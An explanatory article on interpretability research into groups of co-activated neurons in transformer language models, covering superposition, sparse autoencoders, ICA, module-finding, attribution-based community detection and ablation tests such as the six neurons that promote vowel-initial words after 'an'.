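# Co-activated neurons in language models, and how tokens and numbers prime behaviour

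## Neurons in a language model and what it means for them to fire together

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each entry in a fixed vocabulary coming next. Much of this computation happens in tens or hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, after brain cells. Each neuron produces one number at each point in the text. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, has often studied neurons one at a time. Some researchers now think the basic functional unit is a small group of neurons that are active together. They use statistics to look for these groups, test them by switching them off, and edit them to change the model's output.

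Related research starts from the input and examines which words and numbers activate which units, and whether a number in a prompt or in a model's training data can shift an unrelated preference. This research uses the same terms as work on co-activated neurons but relies on different evidence; no study appears to have traced one of these number effects to an identified group of neurons.

### One pass through a transformer layer

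Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or digits. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the residual stream at that position starts with this vector. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream is a running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a late layer can use what a much earlier layer added.

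A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from one token position to another. After "The secretary near the cars" the next word should be "has" and not "have", yet the last token is a plural noun. Only attention can bring the information that the subject is singular from the position of "secretary" to the position of "cars", where the model computes its prediction. The second part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole step in one line:

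new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

The neurons are inside the MLP. A weight matrix turns the residual stream into one number per neuron, a simple nonlinear function transforms each number, and a second matrix, the output projection, converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. A neuron's activation is its value after the nonlinear function. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

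After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector and a fixed output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### A neuron as a detector of patterns

An influential picture of what a neuron does comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They pointed out that an MLP resembles a lookup table. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines what activates it, and a value vector v, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. For an input x,

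MLP output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … , with one term per neuron.

In that model, f was the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each neuron was therefore either inactive (zero) or active to some positive degree.

To find out what the keys detect, researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer was most active on text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer was most active on text about television shows. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, while those in the upper layers mostly responded to topics.

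The value vectors were harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied each value vector with the vocabulary's output vectors, as if it were the model's final state, and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the token that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 upwards, agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The match was much closer for some neurons. One in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of its 50 strongest examples continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". So "detect a pattern, then promote the next word" fairly describes some upper-layer neurons. This description has little direct support in lower layers, possibly because their value vectors do not yet use the same coordinates as the output vocabulary.

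Newer model families such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo have gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream together. One of the readings can have either sign, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on one text and strongly negative on another. The layer adds the neuron's value vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so the same neuron can promote a word in one context and suppress it in another. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 such models. They found that neurons that strengthen the direction they detect outnumber those that weaken it in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend to show the reverse.

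### Why one neuron is often a poor unit

Geva's annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when its patterns have little in common. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Conversely, a prediction rarely comes from a single neuron. In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and in at least 68% of the examples Geva and colleagues checked, the top prediction from that sum did not match the top prediction of any one neuron.

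One explanation for both problems is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions across many neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is Korean". In a small made-up example, three features share two neurons, and each feature pushes the pair's activations in its own direction. The directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Reading a feature back means multiplying each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the two products, and replacing a negative sum with zero.

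| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A read back | B read back | C read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons store all three features without error as long as only one occurs at a time. When A and B occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three occur they cancel. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rare. If each feature is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, B or C also occurs on about 2% of the tokens where A occurs. That figure rises to 75% if each feature is present on half of all tokens. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and no single neuron represents B.

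Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be better represented. These networks all used synthetic data, and the 2022 paper says it is very unclear how much carries over to real models.

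A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions out of a long list:

activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how active that direction is on the current token. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the f values, so most f values are zero on any given token. Given only the two neuron columns of the table above, over many tokens, an ideal SAE would recover the three directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer with 512 neurons and studied the 4,096 directions from one run in detail. A direction learned this way is called an SAE feature, and a person can often tell what it means from the texts on which it is active.

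Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly there and must guess among three words elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof that the model has cleaner underlying features. Researchers also dispute whether SAE features are better units than neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that the two score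 in a similar range on standard tests.

### Three meanings of "firing together"

If single neurons are unreliable units of analysis, the obvious next step is to study groups of them. But "neurons that fire together" has at least three possible meanings, and studies of neuron communities and similar groups do not all use the same one.

In the plainest sense, two neurons fire together if, across many tokens, their activations are high at the same time and low at the same time more often than expected by chance. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on 30% of tokens will both be active on 9% of them by chance. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this kind and looks for sets of neurons that are consistently co-activated under different conditions.

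Neurons can also be said to fire together when they influence the same predictions. Researchers measure this influence with attribution, an estimate of how much one neuron contributed to one prediction. They usually calculate it by multiplying the neuron's activation by a gradient, the amount the prediction would change per unit of activation. Arora and colleagues use this kind of attribution to find the neurons behind a model's choice between verb forms such as "has" and "have". In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons were enough to account for that choice almost completely.

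Neurons can fire together in the first sense but not in the second. For example, two neurons in the last layer, P and Q, could have activations of 0, 2, 4 and 1 for P and 0, 1, 2 and 0.5 for Q on the same four tokens. Q's activation is always half of P's, so the two are perfectly correlated. Each unit of P's activation could raise the score of "has" by 0.5 without changing the score of "have", while each unit of Q's raises both scores by 0.5 because Q promotes verbs in general. On the third token, P would add 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the lead of "has" over "have". Q would add 2 × 0.5 = 1 to both scores, which doesn't change the lead, so only P would influence the choice between the two words.

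Two neurons can also contribute to the same answer without their activations being correlated. If a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one neuron might be active at the token "Dallas" and help the model recall Texas, while another might be active only at the end of the prompt and promote "Austin". These two neurons are never active at the same position.

In the last meaning, two SAE features are active on the same tokens. This differs from the first meaning because a single feature can involve more than one neuron. In the table, feature B alone moves both neurons away from zero, so someone who looks only at the neurons sees two active units where there is one feature. Correlation can also fail to show that features share neurons. If A, B and C appear equally often and one at a time, the correlation between neuron 1 and neuron 2 is exactly zero, although B and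 C each depend on both neurons.

### Cell assemblies, and where the comparison with brains fails

The idea of treating a group of neurons as a unit comes from neuroscience. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one brain cell repeatedly helps another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. People later summarized this rule as "cells that fire together wire together". Cells that are often active together would then form a "cell assembly", a circuit that can stay active briefly after the stimulus ends. Hebb thought these assemblies were the physical basis of perceptions and thoughts.

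A transformer has little of that mechanism. Neurons in the same MLP layer have no connections with each other, and a neuron can affect only later computation, through the residual stream. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting the next token, and two neurons being active together does not by itself strengthen any connection. An activation is a single number, computed once for a token position, with no spike train and no continued activity within the layer. A gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative, which a firing rate cannot be.

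Liu and colleagues rely on a looser analogy. They treat a model's MLP signals over a text as if they were a brain scan over time, and apply a statistical method that neuroscientists use to find brain regions that are active together. The method works on such data, but the signals come from the MLP's output, after the output projection, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. When Arora and colleagues traced the choice of verb form, they needed roughly 100 times fewer units with neuron activations than with the coordinates of the MLP output. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes individual neurons natural units, whereas nothing singles out individual coordinates of the output.

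### Ablation, KL divergence, steering and priming

An artificial network is much easier to experiment on than a brain because a researcher can record every neuron on every token, change any of them, and run the same text again.

Ablation means setting chosen activations to zero, or to their average over many texts, to see what the model does without them. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 3 on almost every text. Setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the model may perform worse because that state is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. Setting it to 3 avoids this problem but makes the neuron look unimportant, even if later layers depend on that constant value.

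To measure how much an ablation changes a prediction, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares two probability distributions, p before the edit and q after it:

KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Identical distributions give zero, and any difference gives a positive number. Suppose that only three next words are possible and that the intact model gives "has" 0.7, "had" 0.2 and "have" 0.1. After an ablation the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are

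- "has": 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.236
- "had": 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.3) = −0.081
- "have": 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) = −0.069

and their sum is about 0.085. With the two distributions swapped, the result is about 0.092, so the order matters and a study has to state which one it uses. KL divergence measures the size of a change and ignores its meaning. A shift from one synonym to another can score as high as a shift from the right answer to a wrong one.

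Steering changes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction by editing its activations while it runs. Unlike ablation, which removes part of the model's activity, steering usually amplifies a neuron, reverses it, or adds a learned direction to the residual stream. In an early example, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used their findings about which words MLP layers promote to cut the toxicity of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by almost half (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, 2022).

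Priming changes a model's behaviour through the input text alone. The term comes from psychology, where it describes how exposure to one stimulus alters the response to a later one. Adding a number before the request "Name an animal" changes the model's activations, as any change of text would, but nobody edits them directly. In a steering experiment, the researcher sets certain activations by hand and so knows which ones changed first. The text added in a priming experiment may alter thousands of activations at once, so researchers cannot tell from a different answer alone which of them mattered.

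## How groups of co-activated neurons are found

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. They form about 105 billion pairs and vastly more groups of three or more, so nobody can test every combination. Researchers first need statistics to pick out promising groups, and they have used at least three methods. One comes from brain imaging, another sorts neurons and texts into matching sets, and a third links neurons that influence the same predictions. These methods use different measures of which neurons act together, so the groups they find range from a handful of neurons to tens of thousands.

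### Networks borrowed from brain imaging

A functional MRI scan records a signal over time at thousands of points in the brain. Neuroscientists usually assume that each signal is a mixture of several sources, and that each source is a network of regions whose activity rises and falls together. Independent component analysis, or ICA, is a standard way to separate these sources. Liu and colleagues apply it to language models, using positions in a text in place of moments in time.

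The input is everything the MLP layers add to the residual stream. In GPT-2 that comes to 9,216 numbers per token, which are coordinates of the layers' output and not neurons. ICA then assumes that

X = AS

where X holds the recorded signals, S holds the unknown sources, and the mixing matrix A holds a loading for each coordinate on each source. A large loading means that the coordinate follows that source closely.

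Only X is known, so the algorithm must have a way to identify the sources. It first subtracts each signal's average and transforms the data so that the signals are uncorrelated and vary equally. Uncorrelated signals can still be mixtures, but the values of a sum of independent signals usually follow a bell curve more closely than those of the signals themselves. FastICA, the version Liu and colleagues chose, therefore finds the combinations whose values least resemble a bell curve and takes those as the sources. For each source, the researchers keep only the coordinates whose loading exceeds a threshold, and call each set a functional network. If the threshold is 0.5, a coordinate with loadings of 0.9 and 0.1 on two sources belongs only to the first network, while one with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 belongs to both.

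Liu and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and two larger Chinese models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B, using news, Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. They decomposed a large batch of texts into ten template networks, then decomposed further texts one at a time to see whether the same networks reappeared. They counted two networks as a match if the coordinates they shared made up more than a fifth of all the coordinates in either. This is a lenient standard, since two networks of 30 coordinates match if they share 11. The researchers justify it by their experience with brain data and by how similar such networks look. The figures here come from the first version of the paper, dated February 2025, which they revised in January 2026.

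Matches were common in GPT-2, where one template had 208 in the Wikipedia texts alone. ChatGLM3-6B had only 19 across all ten templates and all four kinds of text. Liu and colleagues think larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text are too few. The counts are equally consistent with the networks being unstable in the larger model.

They then switched off networks in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify news stories, which was right 86.1% of the time when intact. Accuracy fell to 57.5% when they switched off one network of 36 coordinates, but only to 85.4% for another of 37. Switching off all ten networks, less than 2% of the coordinates, lowered it to 55.6%, whereas switching off a random 15% left it at 84.9%. So a few small sets of coordinates matter far more than most. It is less clear that they matter because they form networks. Coordinates that vary a lot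 tend to have large loadings, so they probably pass the threshold more often. A fairer control would switch off equally variable coordinates chosen without ICA.

The results for the larger models are more dramatic but harder to interpret, because the damage is so general that it reveals little about what any particular network does. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell from 84.4% to zero. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about half, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. In a summarising test, ChatGLM3-6B without one of its networks repeated the number 12,000,000 over and over.

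Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the networks and switching off the rest of the MLP output. GPT-2 scored 84.6% on the news task with 830 of its 9,216 coordinates, and matched the intact model with 1,606. They summarise the results as showing that about 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance, which is roughly right for several tasks. But on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the model needed 2,111 coordinates, or 23%, to come within two points of its normal score.

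Two later papers use canonical ICA, a variant that neuroscientists developed to get stable results across many subjects. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses the networks it finds to decide what to keep when shrinking a model. *FNF* (2026) reports that each family of models has its own networks and activity patterns, in which case a network found in GPT-2 may have no counterpart in Qwen.

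### Sorting neurons and texts at the same time

ICA groups the units but doesn't identify what kind of text each group responds to. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ULCMOD, a framework that searches for the groups and their texts together. In ULCMOD, a module is a set of neurons paired with a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active.

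Yu and colleagues start from a table with one row per neuron and one column per text. The neurons come from three Qwen2.5 models, the largest of which has more than half a million. The texts are 8,400 instructions, 1,200 from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. The search uses 7,000 of them, without their category labels. But they kept only texts that fit exactly one category, so the texts were already easier to separate than ordinary text.

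Each cell contains the neuron's average absolute activation over all tokens in the text, measured in standard deviations above or below that neuron's mean across texts. This scaling keeps neurons with large activations from dominating. Because of the absolute value, a gated neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations count the same.

The researcher chooses the number of modules, K, in advance, and every neuron and every text must go into exactly one module. Yu and colleagues score a sorting by multiplying two quantities:

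score = ξ × B

The first, ξ, is the average cell value over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. It is high when neurons share a module with the texts that activate them. Taken alone, it would reward a sorting with one huge module and several tiny, very active ones. The second quantity prevents this. If module k contains nₖ neurons and mₖ texts,

B = K / (1/(n₁m₁) + 1/(n₂m₂) + … )

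B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, so one small module lowers it sharply. If 100 neurons and 100 texts are split evenly between two modules, each module has a size of 50 × 50 = 2,500, and B is 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10, the sizes are 8,100 and 100, and B is about 198. The uneven sorting would need a ξ almost 13 times higher to be chosen.

No computer can try every possible sorting of half a million neurons, so Yu and colleagues improve one step by step with an algorithm they call IterD:

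1. An ordinary clustering method, such as k-means, produces a first sorting.
2. With the texts held in place, the algorithm takes each neuron in turn, calculates the score with that neuron in each of the K modules, and moves it to the best one immediately.
3. With the neurons held in place, it does the same for each text.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a full round moves nothing.

No move lowers the score, so the process eventually settles. No single move can improve the final grouping, but a different starting point might have led to one with a higher score.

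With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, ξ reached 0.70, meaning that neurons were on average 0.7 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's texts. The overall score was about 50% higher than the best score from five standard clustering methods. That comparison favours IterD because none of the other methods is designed to maximise this score.

A better test uses the modules to predict the texts' categories, which played no part in the search. Yu and colleagues computed each module's average activity for each text and trained a simple classifier to predict the category from those averages. With 15 modules in the same model, the classifier was right on 82.4% of new texts, compared with 79.1% for the best competing method and 14% for guessing. The modules therefore track subject matter, but only slightly better than ordinary clusters. The five competing methods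 did not include random groups of neurons, which would have shown how much of the accuracy depends on how the neurons are grouped.

Another language model named the modules after reading the texts that activated each one most. With 10 modules, one was named "Algorithmic Programming". With 20, narrower modules for debugging and for software and system programming replaced it, and modules for creative, formal and professional writing replaced a general writing module. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. Some other labels describe the form of a prompt, such as "Short, Direct Queries" or text in a language other than English. A module that is active on short prompts may be responding to their length, and the paper reports no ablation tests to show that any module does what its name suggests.

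### Linking neurons that influence the same predictions

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) start from neurons' influence instead of their activity. The team, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, used Llama 3.1 8B and ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. They added about 470,000 prompts for behaviours they expected small groups of neurons to handle, including grammar in four other languages, computer code and quiz questions.

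For each prompt, they look only at the final token, where the model predicts what comes next. Every neuron gets the attribution score

|h · ∂log p/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The product estimates how much log p would change if the activation went to zero. If h is 4 and the derivative is 0.05, the score is 0.2, and switching the neuron off should cut the probability by roughly 18%. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a neuron that works against the prediction can score as high as one that supports it.

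Shilov and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They leave out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where influence is spread over more neurons. Each prompt therefore contributes 150 neurons out of 430,080.

Shilov and colleagues checked the score against a set of neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had already identified as taking part in addition. They ranked the layer's neurons by their average score on four kinds of arithmetic question and looked at the top 40 for each. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain sums, 20 of 26 for questions about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons picked at random would usually include none. The check is easier than the real search because it averages over 256 similar questions and keeps 40 neurons in the layer, while the search keeps five from a single prompt.

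The next step is to count, for every pair of neurons, how many prompts have both on the list. The raw count is misleading because two neurons that are each influential on a great many prompts will often coincide by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore use a z-score, which measures how far the count lies above what the two neurons' individual frequencies would predict. They don't print the exact formula. The invented examples below use the simplest version, in which the two neurons are independent and

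expected count = N × p₁ × p₂

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

N is the number of prompts (ten million), and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of prompts on which the first and second neurons are influential. The standard deviation is close to the square root of the expected count.

| Each neuron is influential on | Expected count | Observed count | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
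| 0.1% of prompts | 10 | 60 | 3.2 | 15.8 |
| 10% of prompts | 100,000 | 100,500 | 315 | 1.6 |
| 0.01% of prompts | 0.1 | 3 | 0.32 | 9.2 |

The second pair coincides over 1,600 times as often as the first, but chance explains nearly all of those coincidences. Two neurons are linked in the graph if z is at least 8 and they coincide on at least five prompts. The first pair meets both conditions. The second fails because its z-score is too low, and it would still fail under a stricter formula that holds each neuron's total fixed, which gives 1.8. The minimum count is there because three coincidences can produce a high z-score when the expected number is tiny, as with the third pair.

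Two neurons can have a high z-score even if they are only weakly related. In the first row, each neuron is influential on 10,000 prompts, but the two share only 60 of them, a correlation of about 0.005. With ten million prompts, even a correlation that weak is easy to distinguish from chance.

The last step divides the graph into groups, which the paper calls communities. Shilov and colleagues use the Leiden algorithm, a standard tool for finding densely linked parts of a graph, with a scoring rule called the Constant Potts Model. Each pair of neurons inside a community adds its z-score minus a constant γ, called the resolution, to the total score. A pair with no link subtracts γ. Suppose neurons A, B and C have z-scores of 300 with one another, and D has a z-score of 60 with each of them. At γ = 32, adding D to the group raises the total by 3 × (60 − 32) = 84, so D joins. At γ = 64, adding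 D would lower the total by 12, so D stays out. At γ = 512, A, B and C are also separated from one another.

No single setting suits every function, so the researchers run the algorithm at 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and pool the results. By the simple formula above, a z-score of 1,024 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, so the higher settings pick out neurons that tend to appear together. The researchers then remove 17 "always on" neurons, which are on the list for more than 20% of prompts, and discard any community of more than 128 neurons. Thousands of candidate groups remain. One has a core of six neurons, each in a different layer, that after "an" promote words starting with a vowel.

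The paper's appendix compares this attribution score with seven others by coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one group passes a set of ablation tests. This comparison uses a smaller run on one million prompts. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons in the same layer between their own groups, which keeps each group's size and each neuron's frequency but destroys the grouping.

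| How the neurons were scored | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction (the method above) | 9.9% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.0% |
| Activation × gradient of the word that actually came next | 8.9% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.7% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's value vector | 2.7% |
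| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.5% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.9% |

Groups built from activation alone did slightly worse than shuffled ones. So for this purpose, it matters a lot whether "firing together" means being active on the same inputs or influencing the same predictions. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the gradient scores, because the ablation tests measure changes in the next-token prediction, which is what those scores estimate. These results don't show that Yu and colleagues' modules are meaningless, since those modules summarise activity over whole texts and nobody has put them through the same tests.

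### Groups these searches miss

A neuron can take part in more than one function, but not every method allows for this. ICA does, since a neuron can have large loadings on several sources. Yu and colleagues put each neuron in one module and suggest looking afterwards at its activity on other modules' texts. The Leiden algorithm also puts each neuron in one community at any given resolution, so a neuron shared by two functions has to go into one group or may cause the two groups to merge. Pooling the groups from six resolutions lets a neuron appear in several of them, but this helps only partly, because each group still comes from a division that allowed no sharing.

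Functions that span several token positions are harder still. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the digits where they occur, while others combine them at the equals sign. Shilov and colleagues analyse activations only at the equals sign, which they name as a limitation of their method. ICA uses every position but groups signals that rise and fall at the same moment, so it would tend to separate the two stages. Yu and colleagues average over the whole text, which could put both stages in one module. Averaging would also join neurons that share nothing except that each responds to something in mathematical text, and it hides brief activity. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token of a 500-token text and is zero elsewhere has the same average as one that stays at 0.02 throughout.

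These methods are most likely to miss rare functions. Ten ICA networks have to account for all of a model's activity, so they are unlikely to capture anything that happens on only a few tokens. In Yu and colleagues' method, the balance term nearly rules out small modules. If one of ten modules had only six neurons and an even share of the texts, B could not exceed 42,000, while the sorting they found has a B of about 36 million, so their search could never return the six neurons for "an" as a separate module.

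Shilov and colleagues can find groups that small, but only if the function appears in the data. A pair of neurons that work together once in ten million prompts will not reach the minimum of five coincidences. The researchers also found that their results were sensitive to the choice of text. The first step can also miss functions that depend on many neurons, each with a slight effect, because it keeps only five neurons per layer.

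## Testing whether a group performs a function

A group of neurons can be active together without affecting the model's answer. Activity that looks meaningful turns up even in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on BERT, a small language model, with its weights set at random. A simple classifier given only the network's activations on 300 film-review sentences had some success at telling positive sentences from negative ones. The activations presumably kept some trace of the words in each sentence, but the network had no mechanism for judging sentiment. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional scenes. When they analysed the scans with the usual statistics of the time, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to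 the photographs.

Attribution comes closer to measuring function, but a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to one neuron. Switching a neuron off is often a large change, and switching off six together can have a much larger or smaller effect than we would expect from the six separate estimates. Shilov and colleagues therefore treat the groups from their search as candidates and test them by switching neurons off on prompts they did not use in the search.

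### Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity

Shilov and colleagues had about 8.9 million such prompts after removing duplicates. They tested a group on a prompt only if at least one of the group's members was among that prompt's most influential neurons. They made all the edits at the final token position.

Each test applies to a set of layers, S, drawn from the layers that contain the group's members. If p stands for the intact model's next-token probabilities, the group has to meet three conditions:

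- Necessity: KL(p, p with the group's neurons in S at zero) ≥ 0.7
- Sufficiency: KL(p, p with all other MLP neurons in S at zero) ≤ 0.2
- Layer necessity: KL(p, p with all MLP neurons in S at zero) ≥ 0.7

In the sufficiency and layer-necessity tests, any of the 17 "always on" neurons in those layers stay active.

If the intact model gives a word a probability of 100%, a KL of 0.7 means that the edit has cut this to about 50%, and a KL of 0.2 means that it has cut it to about 82%. So a group passes if removing it roughly halves the probability of such a word, and keeping it preserves at least four-fifths of that probability.

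The layer necessity test is needed because a group can easily pass the sufficiency test in a layer that doesn't matter. If a prediction stays the same when every neuron in a layer is removed, it will usually also stay the same when all but six are removed. A group in such a layer can pass the necessity test too. Suppose only two next words are possible, "essential" and "crucial", and the rest of the model gives "essential" a 3-point lead. In one layer, the group adds 4 to that lead and the other neurons subtract 4. Removing the group alone changes the prediction to "crucial", but removing the whole layer leaves "essential" ahead by 3.

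| Neurons active in the layer | Lead of "essential" | Probability of "essential" | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 95.3% | 0 |
| All except the group | −1 | 26.9% | 1.07 |
| Only the group | 7 | 99.9% | 0.14 |
| None | 3 | 95.3% | 0 |

The group passes the necessity and sufficiency tests but fails layer necessity, because the layer as a whole contributes nothing to the choice. Shilov and colleagues would therefore not count the group as explaining this prediction.

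### Six neurons that handle "an"

The group that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an" passes all three tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". This figure covers only prompts where the group passes, so it doesn't show how often the group fails on other prompts ending in "an". To find out, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They ran the tests on the group's six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, four of which are always on.

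| Edit to the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Switch off everything except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word initially had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 removes most of it. Switching off six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, but this is a weak control because most neurons have little influence on any one prediction. Six neurons with equally high attribution scores would have been a stronger control.

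A KL of 4.99 means that the words the intact model favoured became about 147 times less likely, on a geometric average. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the group, its top word is "crucial", at 33%, which would fit after "a" but not "an". Predictions for a few prompts hardly change. After "to give you an", for instance, the familiar phrase is probably enough to produce "example".

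Switching off the six neurons does more damage than switching off nearly everything in their layers. One possible reason is that other neurons in those layers promote words that fit after "a", and the six normally outweigh them. Switching off nearly everything would remove that opposing effect too.

### How the six neurons share the work

Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the group passes and tested all 64 ways of switching its six neurons on or off. They kept the other neurons in the six layers off, except for the four that are always on.

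| Members left active | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 restores most of the prediction by itself, but removing it barely changes the prediction when the other five are active. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and can partly replace one another.

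This can happen without any neuron reacting to the loss of another. Suppose that without the group, vowel-initial words trail the alternatives by 3 in score, and that each of six neurons adds 1.5. With all six active, vowel-initial words lead by 6 and have a combined probability of 99.8%. That probability is 98.9% with five active, 82% with three, and about 5% with none. The softmax function flattens out near certainty, so the first removals lower the probability only slightly.

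Tests that remove parts one at a time can mislead when some parts are redundant. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used such a test to check whether a circuit, a small part of a network that supposedly performs a task, contains anything unnecessary. They removed one connection and compared the damage with that from removing a random connection they had added to the circuit. They applied this and two other strict tests to six known circuits. Both hand-built circuits passed all three tests, but two of the four from trained models passed none. A similar test of the neurons for "an" would probably mark every one as unnecessary, even though the prediction collapses when several are removed together.

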